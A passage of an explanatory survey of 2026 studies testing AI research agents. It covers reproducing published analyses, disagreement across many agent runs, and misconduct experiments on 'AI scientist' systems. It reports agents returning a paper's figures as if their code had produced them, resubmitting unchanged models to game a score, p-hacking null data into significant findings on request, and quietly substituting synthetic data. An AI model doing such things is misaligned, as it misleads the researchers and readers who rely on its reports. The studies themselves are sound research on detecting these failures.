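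The written results matched the logs in nearly every run, so a checker who compared reports with logs would have passed most of the faulty analyses. Chat 1 was a partial exception, because its report gave figures from a corrected rerun and did not mention the crash.

Wu and colleagues also asked for a longer narrative summary of each analysis, and a clinician graded the 17 that resulted on interpretation, clinical implications and agreement with the published findings. Eight were satisfactory on all three criteria, and seven had a minor issue on one. The other two contained errors that could mislead a doctor. One stated that a particular drug worked better for reaching 70 letters, but the published study had found no difference. The other came from the run with the inflated concordance, which had also reversed the direction of a second result. This summary stated that better eyesight at the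 start led to a shorter period of good eyesight, and included an explanation for this supposed paradox.

In the original runs, the agent never tested the assumptions behind the hazard model, the main one being that hazard ratios stay constant over time. When Wu and colleagues later told it to run such tests, it checked for collinearity (two explanatory variables carrying much the same information) in 17 of 18 runs.

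The same tests revealed flaws in the published analysis. Several of its variables violated the constant-ratio assumption, and its model did not account for the fact that two eyes can belong to one patient. An agent that reproduced the analysis perfectly would have received full marks despite repeating these flaws.

A model may also have seen the published answer in training. When Wu and colleagues asked Claude about the study in separate sessions, it could give the published 5,978 eyes and the ratio of 1.43, possibly with help from a web search. But when its code produced a count of 5,794, its analyses reported that number. This is good evidence that the agent reported its own calculations rather than remembered results.

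The study used one model and one dataset, which people had already cleaned. It also had no human analysts working from the same instructions, so it doesn't show whether a junior researcher would have lost the same 184 eyes.

### Running the original authors' code

An easier job is to rerun the code and data that came with a paper. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocSci-Repro-Bench, which tests this with 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. A typical task asks for one coefficient from one table, to three decimal places. The team removed titles and authors' names from the files and turned off web search. They had already run each paper's code by hand three times and kept only results that were the same each time, so a wrong answer comes from the agent's error rather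 than a problem in the paper's code or data.

Ten of the tasks are impossible because the data are missing, and the correct response is to say so. Alizadeh and colleagues repeated the test with a copy of the original paper in the folder, and then with an added instruction to try other defensible approaches and choose the results closest to that paper.

| Measure | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
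|---|---|---|
| All tasks answered correctly | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every task correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Tasks with no answer produced | 0% | 17.8% |
| Impossible tasks recognised | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with the paper in the folder | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| The same, with the paper and the instruction to match it | 70.0% | 60.0% |

Most of Codex's failures to answer occurred because the original code called for packages that were not installed, pointed to folders on the author's computer, or relied on old versions of software. Claude Code fixed all such problems and always produced an answer, but this meant that all its mistakes were wrong answers that looked like finished results. Codex was also wrong on about a quarter of the tasks it completed.

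The gap between the agents depends partly on the prompt. *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, an earlier version of the same paper by Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, reports that Codex reached 47.2% with the prompt written for Claude Code. Codex reached 62.1% after the researchers added advice on fixing broken paths and missing packages.

Giving the agents the paper raised overall accuracy slightly, to 94.5% for Claude Code and 65.4% for Codex, but on the impossible tasks the agents took numbers from the paper and returned them as if the code had produced them. This is fabrication in the sense defined earlier, and it is especially damaging in a check that is meant to be independent. A journal that used such an agent to verify submissions would sometimes receive a paper's own figures back as confirmation.

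When the instruction to match the paper was added to runs that already had the paper in the folder, Codex's score fell from 90.0% to 60.0%, but Claude Code's went from 63.3% to 70.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute a further drop to the instruction, but for Claude Code they compare 70.0% with the original 100%, from runs without the paper. Each figure is based on 30 attempts (ten tasks with three runs each), so Claude Code's apparent improvement amounts to two attempts.

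The 93.4% applies to results that people had already managed to reproduce, and the task files told the agents which scripts to run, whereas ordinary packages are messier. Agents can also score higher when they recognise the paper. On 28 social science papers from an older test, CORE-Bench, Claude Code and Codex both answered everything correctly when they could see titles and authors. After Alizadeh and colleagues removed the names, Claude Code's score fell to 88.9% and Codex's to 76.5%.

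### Rewriting the analysis from the description

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 economics and political science papers without giving them the original code. For each paper, the agents received the data, a description of the methods that a language model had extracted from the paper, and the paper's tables with the numbers blanked out. They had to write a program that filled in the tables. All 48 papers had passed an earlier check by human reproducers.

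In early trials, the agents could see the published results and often copied them. The final version therefore confined each agent to its own folder, and the team searched the logs for mentions of forbidden files and for numbers typed directly into the code.

Seven combinations of model and harness took part. The share of coefficients with the correct sign ranged from 75% to 91%, compared with 68% for always guessing "positive". These figures exclude coefficients that the agents never produced. The best system, GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode harness, filled in 86% of the coefficients, so it got the sign right for about 78% of the full set. More than 80% of the coefficients it produced fell within 1.96 standard errors of the original, the usual margin for statistical uncertainty.

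The systems did worse on whole papers. Kohler and colleagues graded each number by its distance from the original, with an A for a difference of up to 2% and a B for up to 20%, then averaged the grades for each paper. No system earned an A on more than about a fifth of the papers, or at least a B on more than 63%. The harness again made a large difference. GPT-5.4 got 91% of signs right in OpenCode but 75% in mini-SWE-agent, a simpler harness. It ran for longer and used far more computation in OpenCode.

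Many of the discrepancies came from problems in the papers. One paper did not explain how its data recorded political parties, and Claude Code assumed that 100 meant Democrats when the correct code was 200. The program ran normally but produced a result for the wrong party. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode guessed correctly. A language model assigned a cause to each discrepancy, most often gaps or mistakes in the paper's description, followed by agent error. This ranking is tentative because people who audited a sample agreed that 49 of 53 discrepancies were real but confirmed the assigned cause in only 33 of those 49.

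A vague paper does not always excuse an agent's error. A human reproducer who could not tell which code meant Democrats might look for a codebook or write to the authors, but the agents guessed a code and continued. When Kohler and colleagues repeated some runs, the guesses and the resulting coefficients often changed, while the overall grades stayed fairly stable.

### Alignment research with a score

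In all these tests, the answer existed before the agent began. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), an Anthropic study, tested whether agents could find something new and used a score to measure their success. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had to correct bad behaviour in small language models. This task is part of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

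For each of ten kinds of bad behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote the code. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score. It could then read the other agents' results on a shared forum and try again.

The score combines three to five public tests of the behaviour. For each test $b$, it measures how much of the distance to a perfect result the training has closed:

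$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, so an agent cannot do well by improving results on one test and neglecting another. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, though its ordinary average would be 53%. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

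| Failure | What the small model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately represents as false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | 60% |
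| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

An agent can raise its score on a benchmark by tailoring its method to that benchmark, so Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents. The top method improved the score on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The chosen methods also improved behaviour in almost all the simulated conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others, which suggests that using several benchmarks mattered a good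 deal.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 proposals from 28 people with at least a year of experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The best agent method beat the best human one on all seven of the ten failures that the proposals covered, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human participants earned $150 an hour.

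The authors do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw a score, whereas the agents could revise their methods repeatedly. On three of the seven failures, no human proposal both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Some of those proposals might have succeeded on a second attempt.

The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. If 150 methods were equally good and random error moved each score by about 3 points (one standard deviation), the highest score would be about 8 points above the true value on average. The hidden tests show that the improvements are real, but the agents still have this advantage in the comparison with people.

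The comparison also depends on which human figure is used. For deception, Anthropic compares an average of 85% across several agent runs with an average of 20% across six human proposals. But it also reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues conclude more modestly that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues excluded all 39 attempts.

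### Why a score helps, and what it misses

A score gives an agent immediate feedback, as failing tests do in software engineering. Data analysis usually lacks such feedback. In Anthropic's study, a training method with a hidden flaw would usually score badly, and the agent could drop it and try another within the hour. The agent that lost 184 eyes received no such signal. Agents are also well suited to work that allows many quick attempts, because they can make 150 of them without tiring, even when most are variations on a familiar idea. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of the proposed methods used the same published technique.

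The score measures only part of what people want. Chen and colleagues checked for damage in three areas of general ability, so a method could have caused undetected harm in other areas. They did not test whether the improvements survive long further training on other tasks. Rare failures often have no benchmark, and if a failure appears only after days of work, an agent could make far fewer attempts than it can with half-hour experiments.

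Known answers have a similar limit, because they exist only for questions someone has already asked. In nine runs, the London team gave Claude the eye data and asked it for research questions. Two graders rated its 18 suggestions 4.2 out of 5 for importance but 3.0 for novelty. The more novel suggestions, such as a question about ethnic disparities, tended to need information that the dataset did not contain.

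## Many runs on the same data

Most questions given to research agents have no agreed answer to grade the results against. Researchers can instead give the same question and data to many agents and compare the reports. If careful reports disagree, the conclusion depends on choices that a reader of any single report would not see.

### Why one dataset allows many answers

The transport officer's question about speed limits and injuries can be analysed in many ways. Her agent could count all injuries, serious injuries or deaths. It could use every year from 2016, start in 2018, or leave out 2020, when the pandemic reduced traffic. If it also had four sensible groups of comparison streets and five sensible statistical models to choose from, there would be 3 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 180 possible analyses. Each complete set of analysis choices is called a specification.

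Human analysts have the same freedom. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same soccer data and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence of bias and nine did not, as Bertran, Fogliato and Wu recount in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026). The teams' odds ratios, which compare the odds of a red card for the two groups, ran from 0.89 to 2.93, according to Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) in *ForkSCOPE*. A ratio of 1 means no difference, so the lowest estimate pointed slightly the other way and the highest put the odds at nearly three times as high. (The split of 20 to 9 may overstate the disagreement, because two nearly equal estimates can fall on either side of the line for significance.)

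Breznau and colleagues (2022) later asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams disagreed even about the direction of the effect, and the analysis choices the organisers could identify explained only 2.6% of the variation. Several tests of agents reuse this dataset.

Studies with human teams take a lot of labor. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, say that a similar project in finance took 343 researchers about 27 years of combined work. Agents can repeat the exercise in about a day, but that also makes it easy for anyone who wants a particular answer to keep rerunning the analysis in search of it.

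### The arithmetic of selection

Having many specifications becomes a problem when somebody chooses among them by their results. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if no real effect exists. Researchers usually call a result significant when this probability is below 5%, so one test of a non-existent effect has a 5% chance of a false positive. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is

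$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

or 64%. Tests that share data tend to succeed and fail together, which lowers the figure. If 20 overlapping tests were worth five independent ones, the chance would be 23%, and if they were all copies of a single test it would be 5%.

P-hacking means trying many specifications and reporting one because it gives the desired result. But a p-value can also be unreliable when the analyst runs only one test. Gelman and Loken (2013) described a "garden of forking paths", in which the analyst looks at the data, runs one test that seems suitable, and would have run a different test if the data had looked different. Agents normally inspect the data before choosing a model, so they face this problem even when their instructions don't favor a particular result.

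### Five personas and 4,946 runs

Bertran and colleagues gave agents three questions, each with its own dataset: the soccer question, whether AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer, and whether ideology and policy positions are more closely linked among people who watch more television news. The team fixed the quantity that every agent had to estimate, so the agents could not disagree merely because they measured different things.

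The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B or Qwen3 Coder 480B. Each agent also received one of five personas, which are instructions that describe the analyst's attitude. One persona described a neutral analyst with no expectation, one an analyst who thought the hypothesis plausible, and one an analyst who thought it implausible. The other two told the agent to look for supporting results, one of them much more forcefully.

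Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models tested, also audited the log of every run and rejected those with invented results, the wrong quantity or no measure of uncertainty. It passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs, or 67%. It rejected 21 to 23% of runs under the neutral and belief personas, compared with 53% and 57% under the two that sought confirmation. Rejection rates by model ranged from 18% for Sonnet to 48% for Qwen3 Coder. Sonnet's rate may be too low because it audited its own runs.

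Conclusions varied widely between runs. On the television question, even the approved estimates ranged from negative to positive. The share of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported was 34 percentage points higher under the most confirmation-seeking persona than under the most sceptical one. On the programming question, the difference was 66 points. The audit reduced these gaps but did not eliminate them.

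Nearly all of the 66-point shift came from instructions to look for support for the hypothesis. Telling an agent only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference. The shift therefore shows how strongly these agents responded when a user asked for a result, and it is a poor guide to their bias in ordinary use.

Variation also shrank when the agents had less to decide. Bertran and colleagues gave them the documented method of one of the original soccer teams and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around that team's estimate.

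### Opposed beliefs, opposed findings

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, reached a more worrying conclusion about beliefs. They chose four questions on which human researchers disagree: how immigration affects public support for welfare, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question they wrote two personas with opposing beliefs. Each persona stated its belief in a short paragraph and then asked for a rigorous analysis, without saying which result to report.

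Twenty agents worked under each persona, for 160 analyses in all. The agents were Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. Each fitted ten specifications in a round and read the results before planning the next round. After ten rounds, it picked one of its 100 specifications as its finding. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

On all four questions, the agents' findings followed their beliefs. For immigration, the researchers compared estimates of how much welfare support changes with each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population. The average estimates of agents with opposing beliefs differed by 2.0 percentage points. The difference was 2.8 points among 42 human teams with known views who had analysed the same data.

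Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relationship. The agents' results still differed by 0.8 points in the direction of their beliefs. That gap can only have come from how they analysed the data.

In the logs, agents with opposite beliefs obtained almost the same results in the first round. The gap between their results grew over the following rounds as they explored different specifications, and it grew again when each agent chose which specification to report.

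In one pair of runs, both agents began with a simple regression and found that more immigration was associated with slightly less support for welfare. The agent with the anti-immigration belief recorded this as a consistent negative effect. The other agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted the result, and decided to compare each country only with itself over time. Either response would look reasonable in a report. Across thousands of specifications, the second agent's adjustment made a positive result less likely, so it wasn't a reliable way to get the answer that agent expected.

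How an agent measured immigration had a larger effect. Specifications that used the stock of immigrants, meaning the number living in a country, tended to give negative results, while those that used the yearly flow of arrivals tended to give positive ones. Agents with the pro-immigration belief used flows more often and stocks less often.

### What the reviewers could see

These comparisons include only analyses that passed a methodological review. The reviewer, an agent running GPT-5.4, passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%), with similar rates for the two sides. Another agent had already repaired any faulty statistics, so 86% is the pass rate after those repairs.

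People with doctoral-level training in statistics checked a sample of 40 analyses, with three reviewers for each. A majority found no major error in 31 of them (78%), but the reviewers often disagreed with one another, and the average reviewer passed only 69%. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 (70%). Two reviewers who passed 86% and 78% of analyses at random would agree about as often, so the result is weak evidence that the AI and the people objected to the same faults.

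Both kinds of reviewer read a structured summary of the chosen specification, about as detailed as a published paper would give. They could judge whether the specification was sound, but they had no way of knowing that the agent had tried 99 others, so the opposing findings could pass.

### Newer models and stated beliefs

Other studies have found that belief alone steers results much less. According to Miao and colleagues' summary, the working paper *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher and colleagues, 2026) found that explicit prompting could push agents into inflating their estimates, while ordinary or one-sided wording shifted results only modestly. This matches the pattern Bertran and colleagues found.

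Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, repeated the immigration experiment with the original prompts and a corrected version of the data. The last column of the table below gives the average difference in z-statistics between agents with anti- and pro-immigration beliefs. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 or below about -2 count as statistically significant.

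| Model | Anti-immigration agents with a significant negative result | Pro-immigration agents with a significant positive result | Difference in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, original study | 12 of 17 | 9 of 17 | −4.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6, repeated | 13 of 18 | 9 of 19 | −4.5 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | None | None | 0.4 |
| GPT-6-Luna | None | None | 0.2 |

(The main text of the original study gives the difference as −5.7, but Gunsilius and colleagues read −4.2 from one of its own figures.)

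The finding therefore held for Sonnet 4.6 but not for two newer models. The change doesn't seem to come from one company's training, because Miao and colleagues had seen similar gaps with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The repeat covered only immigration, where developers have an obvious reason to train for neutrality, so it doesn't show that newer models resist every stated belief.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, also found little effect on estimates. They gave the immigration question to Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and to Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each. They then repeated the runs with a prompt in which the analyst believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. The average estimate moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents, a negligible change in the opposite direction from the belief. The agents changed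 many of their methods, but this had no consistent effect on the results. Unlike the agents in the experiment by Miao and colleagues, they didn't have to produce 100 specifications and pick a headline result, so they had less opportunity to choose among results.

### The same estimates with a different verdict

Alizadeh and colleagues separate the design of an analysis from its verdict, the agent's decision on whether the estimates support the hypothesis. This distinction matters for their last experiment, in which they explicitly asked the agents to favour results that agreed with the hypothesis. The table shows how many of the 20 runs ended with a verdict of support.

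| Agent | Neutral prompt | Stated belief | Request for supporting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The share of Claude Code's verdicts that were supportive rose from 10% to 90%, although its estimates hardly changed. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, which could be chance. Anyone who monitored only the estimates would have concluded that the request had failed.

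This comparison includes every estimate a run computed, and Claude Code computed an average of 53 per neutral run. The full set can stay much the same while the report mostly covers the few results that suit the hypothesis. The finding is therefore compatible with the selection stage in Miao and colleagues' work, where agents also had a wide range of results and reported a favourable one.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change mainly to missing decision rules. A rule might require four of six outcomes to show a significant negative effect before the agent declares support. Without a rule, the agent was free to decide afterwards. By their own counts, this seems to be only part of the explanation. Plans without a rule rose only from 9 of 20 under the neutral prompt to 12 of 20. Since 18 of those latter 20 runs declared support, at least six of the eight with a rule must have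 done so, compared with none of the 11 with a rule under the neutral prompt. A rule seems to offer little protection against an instruction when the agent writes the rule under that same instruction.

### A request for a compelling finding

A user can pressure a model to find a result without stating a belief or saying which direction the result should go. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated a trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants, where the programme had no effect on anything. They asked GPT-6-Luna, the same model that had ignored the immigration beliefs, for a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a further study, and encouraged it to explore the data. It reported a result with a p-value below 0.05 on 97 of 99 datasets.

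The trial had nine outcomes, each measured at two dates. Testing all 18 once would give at least one false positive about 60% of the time if the tests were independent, and less often if they were related. Reaching 98% by chance alone would take about 76 independent tests, so the agent must also have varied other choices, such as the participants it included or the characteristics it adjusted for.

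Other models also did badly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result on 54% of such datasets and GPT-6.1-Sol on 88%. The problem also occurred outside simulated data. The team took three published experiments and gave GPT-6-Luna a treatment to analyze that could have had no effect, and it reported a significant result in 97% of 102 attempts.

The prompt asked the agent to discuss how exploratory its finding was, and a reader who saw that warning might discount the result. But the p-value was still wrong. Agents sometimes corrected for the number of tests they had run, but this did not solve the problem because the data had also influenced which tests they ran.

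### How 150 agents disagreed about market data

The studies so far mostly test whether somebody can steer an agent. Gao and Xiao asked how much agents disagree when nobody tries to steer them. They gave a decade of trading data for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index to 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6. Each agent tested six hypotheses about how the market had changed and reported its estimates as percentage changes per year. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

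The table gives the range containing the middle half of the agents' estimates, before and after grouping the agents by the analysis choice that mattered most. The last column is the share of the variance this choice explains.

| Subject of the hypothesis | Range of the middle half | Range within each group | Most important choice | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 1.45–2.73 | Absolute or signed measure | 17% |
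| Quoted spread | 0.43 | 0.003–0.11 | Logarithm or plain level | 88% |
| Realised spread | 5.28 | 1.26–3.26 | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Volume | 10.69 | 0.11–0.25 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Volatility | 0.54 | 0.005–0.12 | Logarithm or plain level | 21% |
| Price impact | 10.34 | 1.35–2.59 | Type of measure | 62% |

(The within-group range for price impact leaves out a group of six agents whose estimates varied more.)

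Agents disagreed about trading volume almost entirely because some counted the shares traded and others counted their dollar value, which rises with the share price even if trading is no busier. Agents that made the same choice obtained nearly the same number. The uncertainty here is mostly about what the question means, and the user could remove it with a sentence of clarification. Market efficiency is a harder case because no single choice explains much of the spread. The most important choice, whether to use absolute or signed values, could still reverse the sign. The typical estimate was +1.6% a year with absolute values and −0.6% with signed ones.

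Sonnet and Opus also differed consistently in the measures they tended to choose. A user's choice of model may therefore determine the answer without the user knowing it.

Gao and Xiao next tested whether discussion would make the agents' results converge. When the agents revised their work after written reviews from other AI agents, the spread of results barely changed. It collapsed after they saw the five highest-rated reports. Gao and Xiao found that this was largely imitation. The agents adopted the methods in those reports without showing that they were better, so their agreement gives no extra reason to believe the answer.

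### Do agents vary as much as people?

Gao and Xiao found that their agents used a narrower set of methods than human teams had, but Alizadeh and colleagues concluded from the immigration question that Codex matches the methodological diversity of people and that Claude Code exceeds it. An average run produced 18 estimates with Codex and 53 with Claude Code, compared with 16 for a human team.

Counting estimates can overstate diversity, though, because an agent can produce dozens by making small changes to one model. Alizadeh and colleagues also compared models by their similarity, which is the number of choices that two models share divided by the number that appear in either. By this measure, Codex's models were clearly more uniform than people's, with a typical similarity of 0.70 between two Codex models and about 0.45 between two human models or two from Claude Code. Both agents also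 kept to a narrower range of countries than the human teams did.

The agents' analyses also varied in different ways from the humans'. No agent's statistical model matched a human's on all 174 choices that Alizadeh and colleagues compared. Claude Code usually included both the stock and the flow of immigrants in the same model, which none of the 20 human teams in the comparison had done in their main analysis. Many agent runs can therefore reveal analyses that people overlook, but they can't replace the full range of human judgement.

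### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a number that places a reported result among its alternatives. An ordinary p-value keeps the analysis fixed and considers how the result might change with other data. The m-value, short for multiverse value, keeps the data fixed and considers how the result might change with other analyses. Agents first produce a large set of specifications, and a reviewer removes those with major errors. Then

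$$m = 2 \times \min(L, H)$$

where $L$ is the share of the remaining specifications with a result as low as the reported one or lower, and $H$ is the share with a result as high or higher.

Suppose 200 of the agents' specifications are acceptable and a paper reports a strongly negative effect. If three of the 200 give estimates at least as negative, the m-value is 2 × 3/200 = 0.03. Doubling allows for equally extreme results in the other direction. When the estimates are symmetrical around zero, this equals the share of specifications with estimates at least as extreme in either direction, which would be 6 of 200.

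The team built such a set of 4,392 specifications for the immigration question, for about $100, and compared 897 analyses from the 42 human teams with it. If the human analyses had been typical draws from the set, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. Instead, 13.5% did, as did 40% of the significant human results. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of substantial selective reporting.

Many honest human analyses will also look extreme beside the agents' work if people use a wider or simply different range of methods. About 20% of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never produced. An m-value can therefore show that a result is unusual among agent analyses, but not why. An unusual analysis may even be the best one if its author noticed a problem that everyone else missed.

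The m-value also depends on who builds the set. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding a strongly anti-immigration persona would produce more negative results, so a negative result that had been extreme would look ordinary even though its data and analysis were unchanged. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and recommend publishing the protocol with every m-value. When they rebuilt the set with GPT-5.4, 93% of the human analyses stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold, so at least the choice between GPT-5.4 and the original model mattered little.

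### Replaying the agent on smaller samples

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a different check, which exploits the fact that an agent can forget its first attempt and start again. They draw many smaller samples from the data and run the agent's original code on each. This sorts the samples into those where the analysis gives a p-value at least as low as the original and those where it doesn't. Fresh agents then receive the samples with the original instructions, and the researchers count how often they choose the same analysis. The corrected p-value is

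$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{p\,a_1}{p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,a_0}$$

where $p$ is the original p-value, $a_1$ is the share of agents that choose the same analysis on favourable samples, and $a_0$ is the share that do so on unfavourable ones. If the results don't influence the choice, $a_1$ and $a_0$ are equal and the p-value stays as it was.

In one example, GPT-6-Luna worked for an imaginary pro-immigration think tank that wanted a compelling finding. The agent ran the same regression on six welfare questions and reported the one about unemployment because it had the clearest negative estimate, although the think tank would hardly have wanted a negative result. Fresh agents chose this analysis on 79 of 500 favourable samples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones, so the reported p-value of 0.0123 rises to about 0.03 when corrected. The agent had noted in its log that testing the other questions was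 "a breadth check, not a result-driven decision". The fresh agents' choices indicate that results did influence its choice, although the finding remained significant after the correction.

The same analysis had an m-value of 0.23, which is unremarkable. The two numbers are compatible, since a result can be typical of what other analysts would find and still be reported because of its low p-value.

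In simulations with no real effect, the correction reduced false positives from 98% to 5.1%. It required 640 further agent runs for each analysis and made real effects harder to detect. When there was one real effect, a test chosen in advance found it in 79% of datasets, while the corrected test found it in 50%. The method also requires the agent to choose the same analysis fairly often, which it may not do when the instructions are vague. It corrects only for selection by the agent, because rerunning the agent can't reveal whether a user ran it five times and kept the best report.

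### Who decides which analyses are reasonable

Every study of this kind depends on someone deciding which analyses to count. A lenient standard admits poor specifications that make a sound result look fragile, while a strict one can hide real uncertainty and allow whoever sets it to rule out inconvenient results. Miao and colleagues rejected only analyses with an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. Bertran and colleagues, who had an AI auditor score runs on a long list of criteria, acknowledge that any definition of a reasonable analysis depends on the standards someone chooses.

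A reviewer with statistical training can settle only some of these decisions. They can tell when an analysis has ignored the structure of the data, but not whether "immigration" in a policy question means the immigrants already living in a country or those who arrived last year. Both measures are legitimate, and they tend to give opposite answers. Pooling the results and reporting that the evidence is mixed would mislead a person who had only one measure in mind when asking.

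One safeguard is to judge the analysis choices before anyone knows the results. Gao and Xiao built a system in which one agent lists the possible choices for a published study and another rates them against fixed criteria for validity. An agent computes alternative estimates only after the ratings are done, and a further agent checks its work. In a trial on ten papers from a management journal, the published direction of the effect usually held, but in eight of the papers the result stayed significant in fewer than half of the valid specifications. The system rated the main published choice as invalid in three papers. Either the journal's reviewers missed a flaw or the agent misjudged the method, and the share of valid specifications with significant results in those papers depends heavily on which is true.

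Balaji and colleagues have a person decide which analysis options are acceptable. Their system, ForkSCOPE, first extracts the choices from the code of many agent runs, groups them, and links each to the lines that implement it. It also flags choices that appear in the code but not in the written report. During the review, the display shows where the analyses differ but not how each option would change the result, so the reviewer has less opportunity to favour a preferred answer.

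In an ordinary autonomous run, the agent makes these decisions by default. The transport officer could make the most important ones instead by writing down, before the agent opens the data, which injuries, years and comparison streets to use and what result would count as a reduction. She would need to write the rule herself, because Claude Code did not stick to its own rules when the request conflicted with them. She would also need to check that the code followed her plan, because the agents in the eye study often included a variable they had been told to leave out.

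## Experiments that isolate research misconduct

When analysts can defend many different choices, it is hard to show that an agent made a wrong one. But some practices are wrong by almost any standard, such as training a model on its test data. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tests whether agents do such things, using an invented research task in which four different faults would each leave visible evidence.

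They tested two open-source "AI scientist" systems, which take a topic in machine learning and produce a finished paper. Agent Laboratory works through fixed stages, from a literature review to a written report. AI Scientist v2 starts with a file of ideas, then runs a branching series of experiments and keeps the most promising ones. Its developers, Yamada, Lange and colleagues, say in *THE AI SCIENTIST-v2* that it produced the first entirely AI-generated paper to pass peer review at a workshop.

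### Why the task had to be invented

Each example in the task is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the row is labelled yes or no. The system has to design a model that learns the rule from labelled examples. The data are split into the usual three parts: training data for fitting the model, validation data for choosing between versions, and test data for measuring the final version once.

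Luo and colleagues used an invented task. A familiar one would have made the results harder to interpret, because an agent may remember a well-known benchmark from training or, as the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns, find its answers on the live web. They also needed a known limit on the best honest score and two equally suitable metrics. Real tasks rarely have either, but they could build both into an invented one.

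### Choosing convenient benchmarks

A researcher can make a method look good by testing it only on easy problems. The first experiment offered each system 20 versions of the task, at five levels of difficulty, and asked it to choose four. Each version came with a reference score, presented as the best result so far. In a second set of runs, the team removed these scores.

Agent Laboratory named its benchmarks in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it chose the first four on the list, however the list was ordered. Without the reference scores, it did the same in 79.6% of 927 runs. Choosing benchmarks this way is careless, but it doesn't favour easy problems.

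AI Scientist v2 did favour easy benchmarks. They made up 18.0% of its choices when it could not see the reference scores, close to the 20% expected from an even spread, and 47.1% when it could. The share from the two hardest levels fell from 41.5% to 24.9%. However, only about a third of its 1,000 idea files named any benchmarks. The system also had instructions to justify its choice partly by how well the benchmarks matched its algorithm's strengths, which comes close to encouraging a convenient choice.

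### Data leakage and the impossible score

Data leakage happens when information from the test data reaches a model before the test. To detect it, the team secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random. A model that had learned the rule perfectly would still disagree with every flipped label, so it could score at most 80% or 70%. A score well above that limit would mean the model had seen the answers or the agent had tested it on something else.

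Each system ran 20 times. The code showed that AI Scientist v2 had used only part of the supplied dataset or made up a new one in five runs. Four of those runs reported test scores between 97% and 100%. Scores this high look like leakage, but a self-made dataset need not contain any flipped labels, which would explain them. Agent Laboratory used a subset in one run and synthetic data in another, where the reason recorded in its log was faster training or prototyping. Neither of those two papers disclosed the change, and the papers from AI Scientist v2 sometimes omitted it too.

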